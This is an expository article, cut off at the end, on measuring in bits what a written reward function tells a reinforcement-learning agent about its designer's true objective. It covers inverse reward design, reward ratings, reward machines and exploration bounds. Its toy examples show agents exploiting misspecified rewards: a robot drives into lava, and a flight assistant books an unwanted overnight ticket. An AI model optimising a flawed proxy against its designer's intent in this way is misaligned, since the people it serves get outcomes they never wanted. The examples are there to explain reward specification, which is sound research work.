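# How much a written reward function tells an agent about what its designer wants

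## What does it mean for a reward function to carry information?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The designer can write the rule for assigning rewards as code, called a reward function, and give it to the agent. Alternatively, the agent can infer the objective from rewards and ratings that arrive one at a time and often contain errors. In both cases, a person is trying to tell a machine what they want. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gave engineers a way to measure communication in bits. To count the bits in a reward function, we first have to decide whether we are measuring information about the code or about what the designer wants.

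### A robot, a lawn and some lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target across grass and dirt. If the ground is divided into a grid, the example illustrates most of the terms needed here. A state is the robot's situation at one moment, here the square it stands on and the kind of ground there. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives a probability for every possible move in each state and at each time step. An episode is one attempt, from the starting square until the robot reaches the target or runs out of time. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the return is the sum of those numbers over the episode. The best policy has the highest return on average.

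Suppose Alice's program gives 10 for the target, −1 for a square of dirt, −3 for a square of grass and 0 for anything else. She tries the robot on a lawn with dirt paths and it does what she hoped. Then it comes to a field of lava, which she never thought about. A detour over six squares of dirt has a return of 4 and a shortcut over two squares of lava has a return of 10, so a robot that maximises the return drives into the lava.

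The true objective, r*, is the reward function that would express what Alice wants in every situation. It might assign −1,000 to lava. Nobody has written it down, and the agent never sees it directly. The written reward function, r̃, is the program Alice wrote, with its values of 10, −1, −3 and 0. Many researchers call it a proxy or programmatic reward function. The observed rewards are the numbers the robot receives on the squares it crosses.

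Treating r* as one definite function is an assumption. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward function of the usual step-by-step kind can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, one of which rules out circular preferences. Some ordinary-sounding goals don't satisfy them all. For example, "Go as fast as you can while keeping the average damage under this limit" can break two of the axioms. The assumption seems harmless enough for a robot on a lawn.

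An agent can have several kinds of access to r̃. With exact access, it can read the written function and evaluate it on any situation, visited or not. A robot with this access could work out that lava scores 0 without going near any. *Inverse Reward Design* uses this set-up, and the agent has to infer r* from the written function. With output-only access, as in most reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number after each step but can't see the function that computes it. The robot would have to drive onto lava to find out what lava scores.

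A reward observation is noisy when it differs from the value it is meant to report, either by chance or through a systematic error. Shannon distinguished chance errors from "distortion", in which the same signal always produces the same output. If different signals always produce different outputs, the receiver can undo the distortion. For example, an agent that knows its meter doubles every reward can halve the readings. But if a camera always registers grass as dirt, the receiver cannot tell the two apart afterward. Chance errors differ from both kinds of distortion because the receiver cannot know which observations they affected.

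### Bits, with coins

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before they observe anything. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. When N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so eight of them make 3 bits. The logarithm makes the entropies of independent events add, so two independent fair coins have 2 bits.

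A message can be long without carrying any information. Shannon gave the example of a machine that computes the digits of π. It can print digits forever, but its output has zero entropy because the receiver could build a second machine that prints the same digits.

Mutual information measures what one quantity reveals about another. In the Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science it is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable given the other:

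I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The measure is symmetric, so Y reveals as much about X as X does about Y. Say that somebody flips a fair coin in the next room and calls out the result. If the calls are always right, each one carries 1 bit. If one call in a hundred is wrong, at random, the natural guess is 0.99 bits, and it is too high. Shannon worked this case out: the listener does not know *which* calls are wrong, that uncertainty costs 0.081 bits per call, and 0.919 remain. If half the calls are wrong, then half are still right, yet they carry nothing at all. The listener might as well flip a coin of their own.

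Now let the listener pass each call on to a third person, again with one random error in a hundred. By my-neighbour-told-me arithmetic the third person ends up with about 0.86 bits per flip, and no amount of cleverness on their part will bring back the rest. This is the data-processing inequality. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a Duke University course on information theory, states it for any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y:

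I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) and I(X; Z) ≤ I(Y; Z)

We can prove this by splitting what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways. The total equals what Z reveals plus whatever Y adds. It also equals what Y reveals plus whatever Z adds, which is nothing once Y is known. So what Y reveals equals what Z reveals plus an amount that cannot be negative.

Processing data can discard detail without losing information about the quantity of interest. If you toss a biased coin a hundred times and record only the number of heads, you lose the order of the tosses, but the count still contains all the information they gave about how biased the coin is.

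### From the objective to the rewards

Alice's case is a chain of the same kind:

r* → r̃ → observed rewards

The first arrow represents Alice writing her program. The second represents the program running on the squares the robot visits, plus any errors along the way. The agent can therefore get very different amounts of information about r̃ and about r*.

Suppose the robot initially knows only that Alice is equally likely to mind or not mind each kind of ground, independently of the others. If the world contains dirt, grass and lava, r* has eight equally likely versions and carries 3 bits. Her program records her views of dirt and grass correctly but always returns 0 for lava, so r̃ has four equally likely versions and carries 2 bits, one fewer than r*.

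| What the robot gets | Bits about r̃ | Bits about r* |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the program | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sees the reward for one square of dirt | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| The same, with one report in a hundred wrong | 0.92 of 2 | 0.92 of 3 |
| Reads a program in which Alice set the lava value by a coin flip | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reads the original program in a world with twenty kinds of ground | 2 of 2 | 2 of 20 |

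The robot in the last row has exact access, so it has no uncertainty about r̃ and can compute the score of any square in the world. It still lacks nine tenths of the information about r*. Rereading the program or running it on more squares will not help, because both only process what the robot already has. The coin-flip row is a milder case, in which the robot learns an extra bit about the code that is unrelated to Alice's wishes.

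The inequality limits only the information that passes through r̃. A rating of the objective is a noisy judgement that comes directly from the designer's wishes, not from the written function, so r̃'s limits do not apply to it. The surroundings can also carry information: if Alice's footprints curve widely around the lava, a robot could learn something from them that is not in her code.

Bits measure how surprising a message is, regardless of its importance; Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In the toy world, the missing bit about lava counts exactly as much as the bit about grass, although only lava can destroy the robot. The number of bits in a reward function also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. A robot whose makers had already built in "Alice does not like losing robots" would have less than 3 bits left to learn.

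### Code length as a ceiling

Working out I(r*; r̃) for a real program is hopeless in most cases, since nobody can list the possible versions of r* with their probabilities. An upper limit is easy to get, however, and it is the length of the program. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove this for any message M of exactly k bits from which an agent constructs its reward function. The message depends on r*, the reward function depends on r* only through the message, and so

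k ≥ H(M) ≥ I(M; r̃) ≥ I(r*; r̃)

A string of k bits has at most 2ᵏ possible values, so its entropy is at most k bits. Its mutual information with r̃ cannot exceed its entropy. The last step follows from the data-processing inequality. If the designer can also vary the string's length, the length carries information too, so the limit is slightly looser. Conveying 1,000 bits about r* still requires strings that average at least about 989 bits.

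A program of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, thus conveys at most 8,000 bits about what its author wants. This holds even if the program can score a billion different situations, because all the scores come from the same 8,000 bits, just as the digits of π can come from one short routine. The limit also applies when engineers fit a reward function to a record of people's choices. The function then conveys at most as many bits as the record contains when compressed as far as possible. Marklund and colleagues mostly use the inequality in the other direction, to argue that a safe objective would take an impractically long message.

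Alice's few lines might call a terrain recogniser trained on a million labelled photographs. If the labels depend on what Alice cares about, they are part of what she has communicated, and k has to include them. The recogniser adds nothing to k if it would have been the same whatever she wanted, because it is then shared background, like the programming language.

A program can also convey far less information than its ceiling, and each inequality in the proof corresponds to a different kind of waste. First, the text may be predictable, so that H(M) is less than k. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, and code has keywords and closing brackets that a reader could fill in. Second, some differences in the text don't change the function, such as variable names, comments and the order of independent lines. (An agent might learn something from the comments, but then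 it is reading more than the reward function.) Third, some of the function may reflect something other than the designer's wishes. Alice put −3 on grass but might have put −2.5 on another day, and lava got 0 because that was the default. Her mistakes also belong in this category. If her program for the toy world is a hundred characters long, it contains 800 bits of code and conveys two bits about what she wants.

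## Which tells more: the written function, samples of it, or ratings of the objective?

Suppose Alice's robot is in a larger world with six kinds of ground: grass, dirt, gravel, sand, mud and lava. Each kind is equally likely to be good or bad in Alice's view, independently of the others, so r* holds 6 bits. Her program correctly scores grass, dirt, gravel and sand, giving +1 for good ground and −1 for bad. She forgot mud and lava, so the program gives them its default score of 0.

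The robot can read Alice's program, drive around and collect the program's scores through an unreliable sensor, or ask Alice to rate the ground herself. At first, it learns the most about what she wants by reading the program, but it eventually learns more from her ratings because she can judge mud and lava, which her program leaves out. It never learns more from collecting scores than from reading the program.

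### Reading the program

A robot that reads the program learns for certain Alice's view of four kinds of ground, but nothing about her view of the other two. The program gives it 4 bits of information about r*, reducing its uncertainty from 6 bits to 2.

The robot learns more because it can recognize 0 as a default. Suppose instead that the program gave forgotten ground +1, the same as good ground, and that the robot saw the six scores and knew two were defaults, but not which two. Any +1 might then be an oversight. Averaged over the possible programs, the robot would learn 2.91 bits about r* from the list. The change of default alone would reduce the information by more than one bit.

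### Reports with errors

If the robot sees only the program's outputs, through a sensor that reports the wrong sign one time in ten, the sensor is a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces this kind of channel with a disk drive that stores each bit wrongly with probability f.

Call the true sign X and the reported sign Y. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can work it out from the side of the report:

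I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The first term is 1 bit. Good and bad ground are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, so the reports also split evenly. The second term is the uncertainty about the report for someone who already knows the true sign. That person is unsure only whether an error has occurred, which is like a coin that lands one way with probability f. Therefore

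I(X; Y) = 1 − H₂(f), where H₂(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

With f = 0.1, H₂(f) is 0.469 and each report carries 0.531 bits. One report on each of the four kinds of ground that Alice scored gives 4 × 0.531 = 2.12 bits, about half of what the robot would get by reading. If f were 1, each report would carry a full bit, because the robot could reverse them all.

A robot that asks the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict maximises H(Y) but ignores the second term, H(Y | X). *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a grid world, where a robot chooses a square and asks an expert to demonstrate the way from there. One corner is a jail that nobody can leave. All moves in the jail are equally useless, so the expert picks among them at random, which makes the answer as unpredictable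 as possible. An earlier method that chooses squares by how unpredictable the expert's move is can ask for demonstrations from the jail forever and learn nothing.

A second report on the same ground gives the robot less information than the first. After one report, the robot is 90% sure of the sign. The second report will agree with the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the robot's uncertainty about what the second report will be is H₂(0.82) = 0.680 bits. Noise accounts for 0.469 of these bits, which leaves 0.211 bits of information about the sign. Together, the two reports give 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits if their errors are independent.

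If Alice also errs one time in ten, the arithmetic for her ratings is the same, except that X is now her own view of the ground and she can rate all six kinds. One rating of each kind gives 6 × 0.531 = 3.19 bits, and two of each give 6 × 0.742 = 4.45 bits.

| Observations of each kind of ground | Sampled scores, four kinds: bits about r* | Alice's ratings, six kinds: bits about r* |
|---|---|---|
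| 1 | 2.12 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 4.45 |
| 3 | 3.45 | 5.17 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 5.74 |
| More and more | approaches 4 | approaches 6 |

The robot could also sample the scores of mud and lava, but it would see only zeros, because the program returns 0 for both regardless of what Alice thinks of them.

### The cap and the crossover

The limit of 4 bits in the middle column doesn't depend on the sensor. Whatever the number of samples S₁, …, Sₙ, and however cleverly the robot chooses where to take them, they depend on r* only through r̃, and the data-processing inequality gives

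I(r*; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ I(r*; r̃)

A better sensor or a longer drive brings the robot closer to the right-hand side. Neither can take it past.

Ratings of the objective have no such cap. If Alice rates every kind of ground many times, with independent errors and an error rate below one half, the majority of her ratings will almost certainly be right for every kind. The information her ratings provide then approaches H(r*).

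The agent still usually learns more from reading the program than from a few ratings. If Alice spreads her ratings evenly across the kinds, they give more information than the program once she has made ten, when one rating of each kind and a second rating of four kinds add up to 4.03 bits. She would need about sixty if three in ten of her ratings were wrong.

The robot can also combine these routes. If it reads the program and then asks Alice for one rating each of mud and lava, it has 4 + 2 × 0.531 = 5.06 bits. With ratings alone, spread evenly, it would need eighteen questions to get as much information. So the robot does best here by using ratings to fill the gaps in the program.

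*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general way to combine such sources. It treats a written reward function, a comparison of two behaviours and a push on the robot's arm as choices made by a person who is exponentially more likely to choose better options. Each choice is then evidence about the intended reward, and the robot can multiply the probabilities together. When a simulated robot selected the type of feedback with the largest expected information gain, it did best by asking for demonstrations at first, while it knew little, and for comparisons later, to settle the details. A demonstration is not a program, but the order is similar in that a broad message comes before narrow questions.

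### What the comparison assumes

The program would look better in this example if Alice's views of the different kinds of ground were related. Suppose her view of mud matches her view of sand nine times in ten, her view of lava matches her view of gravel equally often, and the robot knows this. The program's line for sand then gives the robot 0.531 bits about mud, as much as one rating of mud would have. Because mud and lava are now partly predictable from sand and gravel, r* holds only 4.94 bits, and the program conveys 4 of those bits.

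Marklund and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which outcomes fall into known groups that each share one true reward, and rewards in different groups are independent. If mud belonged to the same group as sand, the robot could fill in the missing score with certainty. If mud were the only outcome in its group, the rest of the program would be no help.

An agent can also infer a pattern that isn't there. In simulations from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the true reward depended on combinations of features. When the agent wrongly assumed that each feature added its own amount, it ended up with little uncertainty about the reward but still chose badly in new environments. Under its own model, it had gained many bits of information. Mutual information is a reliable measure of learning only if the agent's model of how the evidence arises is right.

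The ratings must be free of systematic error. If Alice always mistakes wet gravel for mud, she will make the same mistake when asked again.

Treating each piece of feedback as independent evidence can also waste information, especially when the person chooses what kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the sensible choice was to switch the robot off. A robot that considered the corrections the person had not made became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that considered only the switch-off. Similarly, if Alice volunteers opinions only about ground that worries her, her silence about sand may be weak evidence that sand is fine.

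The most important assumption is that Alice rates mud and lava. She forgot them when she wrote the program, and she may well forget them again when she gives ratings. If she rates only grass, dirt, gravel and sand, her ratings have the same 4-bit limit as her program and take longer to reach it. Ratings can exceed that limit only if someone or something brings up the cases she overlooked.

Mindermann and colleagues give an example of how an agent might do this. A designer, also named Alice, wants an assistant that buys cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a nonstop flight for $7, and she considers the job done. The assistant never had reason to choose an overnight flight during testing, so she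 doesn't notice that the function has no penalty for one. Later the assistant buys a cheap overnight ticket.

Their remedy is to have the designer pick the best of a small set of reward functions. In the flight example, both options ignore stops but weigh price against overnight travel differently. One would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight Alice wants, but if she chooses the second, the assistant learns that she minds flying overnight. It could not have learned this from a single finished reward function, which only shows which behaviour she liked best in the cases she tested.

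Asking a designer to compare pairs of functions can reveal much more than asking for the best of a large set. When a perfectly rational designer picks the best of 100 candidate functions, the answer carries at most 6.6 bits. Enough pairwise comparisons could rank all 100, and a full ranking can carry about 525 bits. In simulations with noisy answers, small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than one large set did, after as few as five questions. A large set was better for the first question, much as Alice's robot does best to read the whole program first. All the answers came from a model of a designer, so the experiments don't show how well real people would answer such questions.

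Even with this method, the agent can only ask about features that occur in the training environment. In the Lavaland experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that environment has no lava, so no choice between behaviours there depends on lava's score. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the agent proposes new environments to the designer, choosing those where her next reward function is likely to reveal the most. An agent can also keep learning after deployment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and that the designer could give feedback as she watches it act. Alice's robot, for example, could stop at the first patch of lava and ask before driving on.

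### Bits are not value

The robot's lack of the bit about lava doesn't matter if there is no lava where it works. But suppose a strip of lava lies across the direct route to the target. On Alice's true scale, the robot loses 4 points by driving round it. If it drives across, it loses nothing if lava is good and 100 points if lava is bad.

A robot that treats the program's 0 as Alice's actual score for lava drives across and loses 50 points on average. A robot that recognises the 0 as a default goes round and loses 4. If either robot knew Alice's view of lava for certain, it would drive across when that was safe and go round when it wasn't, for an average loss of 2. Learning that one bit would therefore save the first robot 48 points on average and the second robot 2.

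A rating can carry information and still be worth nothing on its own. Suppose the careful robot gets one rating of lava, with the usual error rate of one in ten. If the rating is "bad", the robot goes round. If it is "good", there is still a 10% chance that lava is bad, so driving across would lose 10 points on average, and the robot goes round anyway. The rating carries 0.531 bits but doesn't change the robot's route. A second rating adds only 0.211 bits, but if both are "good", the chance that lava is bad drops to about 1.2% and the robot should cross. Together the two ratings are worth 1.14 points.

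It follows that the question with the most bits may not be the best one to ask. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024)

 describes the usual practice, which is to pick the question whose answer has the most mutual information with the reward function. The same paper notes that this beat earlier methods on several measures, but that it may be the wrong aim for an agent that needs something other than low uncertainty about the reward.

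*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four items, a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has time for only four moves. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings of those two items can't affect the choice of route, even if they reveal something about the person's tastes. The robot therefore needs ratings of only the apple and the corn, whereas a method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask for all four.

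Their algorithm finds the two plausible policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question whose answer would reveal the most about that difference. They chose to learn this difference rather than which policy is best because it hardly matters which of two nearly equal policies is better. In simulated driving and robot-control tasks, the method matched or outperformed earlier ones with significantly fewer questions.

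Bajgar and colleagues separate the two aims in the same way and give a different rule for choosing questions under each. If the aim is to learn the reward function, perhaps to study what drivers care about, the agent should keep reducing its uncertainty everywhere, but if it only has to act well, it can stop asking about a state once it has identified the best action there, even if it is still very uncertain how much better that action is than the others.

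## What does reading the reward function add to seeing its outputs?

A robot that samples the scores of Alice's program for long enough learns as much about her wishes as one that reads the program. Reading mainly saves time, and how much depends on what else the robot has to learn. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) argues that there is little reason to hide the function from the agent, because somebody has to program the rewards and could usually hand over the code as well.

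An agent with the code can score squares it has never visited, so it can also plan without trial runs if it has a map and knows how its moves work. It needs to get that knowledge from another source, because the reward function specifies only rewards. The standard planning method, value iteration, works backwards from the end of the task and records the best return the agent can still get from each square.

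The code also shows how the programmer divided up the task. Suppose a robot has to fetch the mail and deliver it to an office, and its reward is 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone that picking up the mail is a halfway point. The code must keep track of whether the robot has the mail, because entering the office without it earns nothing.

### The mail robot

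Toro Icarte and colleagues propose writing such functions as *reward machines*, which put the stages in a form that a learning algorithm can use. A reward machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and rules that give the next state and the reward when certain events happen. In their simulated office, the robot must also avoid stepping on the decorations. The machine for the mail task then looks like this:

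| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail | Robot reaches the mail | Carrying mail | 0 |
| No mail | Robot steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| No mail | Anything else | No mail | 0 |
| Carrying mail | Robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Carrying mail | Robot steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |
| Carrying mail | Anything else | Carrying mail | 0 |

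A separate piece of code, the labelling function, takes each step (the old square, the action and the new square) and returns the set of events that occurred, which the machine uses as input. For a step onto the office square it returns {office}, and for most steps it returns the empty set. In this simple version, the reward depends only on the machine state and the events. In the general version, each machine state supplies a whole reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force the robot applied.

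The robot's square and the machine state together are enough to predict the reward and choose a good action, but the square alone is not. In a corridor between the mail and the office, for example, the robot should go one way before it has the mail and the other way afterward. Any ordinary learning algorithm can therefore solve the task if it treats each pair of square and machine state as a single state.

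### One step, two lessons

Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q, of the return that will follow each action in each situation. For a robot on square s with the machine in state u, the update after action a is

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ and u′ are the new square and machine state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. When the task finishes, the term with γ drops out.

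Suppose the corridor has five squares, with the office on square 1 and the mail on square 5. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Before it has found the mail, the robot steps left from square 2 into the office. With ordinary Q-learning, it learns only that entering the office without mail earns nothing. But a robot that can read the machine can look up what the same step would have earned with mail, and update that estimate too. Later, still without mail, the robot steps left from square 3 to square 2.

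| Step in the world | Machine state | Reward | Estimate for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | No mail (real) | 0 | stays at 0 |
| 2 → 1 | Carrying mail (imagined) | 1 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 → 2 | No mail (real) | 0 | stays at 0 |
| 3 → 2 | Carrying mail (imagined) | 0 | rises from 0 to 0.225 |

The last figure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, because being on square 2 with mail now has a positive estimate. The robot has therefore begun to learn the delivery before picking anything up. Without the imagined steps, all its estimates for the second stage would still be 0 when it reached the mail, and it would have to find the office by chance again.

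Toro Icarte and colleagues call the imagined steps counterfactual experiences. After every real step, the agent runs the same events through the rules of each state in the machine, which generates one experience per state. With ten states, the agent gets ten learning examples from one real step.

The imagined steps are legitimate because the machine state has no effect on how the world changes, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) explains. Stepping left from square 2 leads to square 1 with or without mail. If a heavy mailbag slowed the robot down, the bag's weight would have to be part of the world's state. For the same reason, the classic proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy still holds with counterfactual experiences, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

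The robot learned nothing new about r̃ from the imagined rewards. In the first step, it learned only that "left" leads from square 2 to square 1. Reading the function let the robot use that fact in both stages of the task.

### Laps, crafts and coloured balls

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared agents that use the reward machine's rules with a baseline that runs the same learning algorithm without them. The baseline still receives the machine's current state as an input, which identifies the current stage of the task. An agent that receives only rewards would often lack this information, so its disadvantage could be larger than the one they measured.

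In the office world, the agents learned four tasks at once, including the mail task, in 60 independent runs. With counterfactual experiences, Q-learning quickly found optimal policies for all four and far outperformed the baseline. The gap was smaller when the agents learned only the hardest task, presumably because there was less experience to share. The gap was much larger in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where the ten tasks included making a bridge out of wood and iron. Rewards there were so rare that the authors call plain Q-learning "hopeless".

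The next experiments used worlds with continuous positions and speeds, where neural networks estimate the returns. In "water world", the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order of colours, and counterfactual experiences again led to the best policies. The difference was most striking in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints that earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. With counterfactual experiences, it completed an average of 9 laps per episode by the end of training. The baseline algorithm, DDPG, did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps.

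Those gains are in experience, and the agent often pays for them in computation because it makes several updates per step. These are the average running times for a single task:

| Domain | Baseline | With counterfactual experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Water world | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours |

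The total time for all ten water world tasks rose from 3.1 to 23.4 hours. This is a good trade for a physical robot, whose steps are slow and wear out its parts, but less obviously so for a fast simulator.

Counterfactual experiences help only if the agent can reach a later achievement by accident while working on an earlier one. A second HalfCheetah task had a chain of markers, with the reward at the last one. The robot could not get there by accident, so imagining itself at a later stage rarely yielded a reward. Some runs with counterfactual experiences reached the end in 120 steps, but performance was unreliable. The agent did better when it used the machine to learn a separate skill for each move from one machine state to the next, with a bonus for completing the move. It then reached the last marker in under 90 steps.

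Learning separate skills was often faster at first but tended to settle on worse policies. In the lap task, the robot ran at full speed to each marker, overshot it and had to turn back. It finished about 6 laps instead of 9. In the office, an agent trained this way goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another is better placed for the delivery.

The paper also tests a method that plans over the machine's states, as if they were a small environment, and uses the results to add intermediate rewards. These rewards don't change which policy is best. They helped ordinary Q-learning in the grid worlds but not in the continuous ones.

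### More kinds of machine

An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, give the example of an agent that must visit A a number of times that varies by episode, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. A machine with a counter can handle this task with two working states, one that counts up and one that counts down, and the agent can still learn from counterfactual experiences. With two counters, such a machine can express anything a computer can compute.

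Other extensions change which experiences the agent can imagine. In *About Time* (2025), rewards depend on timing, and the agent varies clock readings and delays as well as machine states. It considers only clock readings close to the real one because there are so many combinations. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines counterfactual experiences with hindsight replay, in which the agent treats a place it happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

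All these methods rely on the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed that it never makes mistakes, and noted that if an event detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to. The detector might indicate that the robot is carrying mail when it isn't, and then even a perfect copy of the rules would give the robot the wrong reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this problem.

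### Exploring without a goal

Experiments like these compare particular algorithms. Theorists have asked how many episodes the best possible algorithm would need, with and without early knowledge of the reward function. In reward-aware exploration, the agent has access to the rewards while it explores. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced reward-free exploration, in which the agent first explores without rewards. It is then given a reward function and has to find a good policy from the data it has already collected, so the data must be good enough for every possible reward function. In both settings, the agent starts without knowing how its actions affect the environment.

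The answers depend on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps per episode H, and the shortfall ε that we will accept in the average return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the simplest, "tabular" case, the agent has to learn about each state separately, and its world may follow different rules at each step of the episode. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks, the numbers of episodes are:

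| What the agent has to do | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Explore with one known reward function | SAH³/ε² |
| Explore blind, then optimise a limited number of functions fixed in advance | SAH³/ε² |
| Explore blind, then optimise any function at all | S²AH³/ε² |

The dependence on H in the last row was uncertain until recently. Jin and colleagues gave an algorithm that needs S²AH⁵/ε² episodes and proved that any algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε². Others improved the algorithm, and Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that H³ is the best possible.

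In a world of 100 squares, the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 100. To see where this factor comes from, suppose one action takes the robot to any of 1,000 squares with about equal probability, and the robot has tried it 10,000 times. If the reward function is fixed in advance, with a reward of 1 on half the squares and 0 on the rest, the robot needs to estimate only one average reward, and its estimate will typically be off by about 0.005.

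But each square has come up only about ten times, give or take three. Someone who picks the reward function afterward could place the 1s on exactly the squares that came up too often, and the robot would then overrate the action by about 0.13. The robot would need more than 600 times as many tries to reduce this error to 0.005, and that multiple grows in proportion to the number of squares. Jin and colleagues' proof uses worlds of this kind, and its two factors of S come from the number of places where the robot has to choose and the number of places each choice might lead.

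Alice, however, has only one reward function, and she doesn't choose it to exploit the robot's sampling errors. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could explore in fewer episodes if the reward function was fixed in advance but hidden. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that it can. For a limited number of fixed reward functions, exploring without seeing them takes SAH³/ε² episodes, which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case even if it knows the function from the start. So an agent needs the extra factor of S to prepare for every possible reward function, but not just because it hasn't yet seen the one that matters.

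This result originally held only for tiny values of ε, because the full formula has a second term that dominates at larger values. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants, the second term in Li and colleagues' formula dominates unless ε is below about two trillionths. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises that threshold to about 1/2,000.

The HalfCheetah result, where knowing the function made the difference between 9 laps and none, is compatible with these bounds because they describe the hardest possible worlds and the best possible explorers. In a particular world, a robot that knows its target is in the east may not have to map the west. DDPG is also not a sophisticated explorer, and if it never completes a lap, it has no lap reward to learn from. The machine's states also add to what a robot must learn if it doesn't know the machine's rules. In a building of 100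 squares, a mail robot that treats every combination of square and stage as unrelated has 200 states to learn about, while one that knows the rules only has to learn how to move between the 100 squares.

### When knowing the function doesn't help

Few realistic worlds are small enough for a table. In a linear model, the agent describes each state and action by d numbers, called features, and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next states are weighted sums of these features. What the agent learns in one state therefore also applies to similar states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that explores such worlds without seeing the reward function. After about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, it can find a near-optimal policy for any linear reward function. The paper also proves that an agent that knows the reward function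 needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. The two bounds differ only in the power of H, and Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues expect further work to close that gap.

The gap closes because the reward-aware problem becomes harder. The proof starts from a game in which a player chooses a direction in d-dimensional space and wins with a probability that depends on the direction. Finding a good direction takes about d²/ε² rounds. The proof then embeds this game in a world where the player knows the rewards and is uncertain only about where an action leads. Reading the reward function would not help the player, because it contains no information about the odds of winning.

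More generally, an agent usually needs less experience to learn the rewards than to learn how its actions change the state. To explore thoroughly, it has to try every action many times in every state it can reasonably reach, and as Jin and colleagues point out, it would see the rewards along the way. A world of 100 squares and 4 moves whose rules don't change has 400 rewards, and without noise the agent learns each one by trying that move once in that square. The same world has 400 × 99 = 39,600 independent transition probabilities, which the agent can estimate only through repeated visits.

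However, the comparison counts episodes rather than human effort. If a person has to score every step, providing 400 rewards may take more effort than simulating a million moves. The access the agent needs also depends on the form of the reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that their method needs only the rewards along the paths the agent has travelled if the reward is linear in the features, but otherwise must be able to evaluate the function everywhere.

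### When the agent already knows the world

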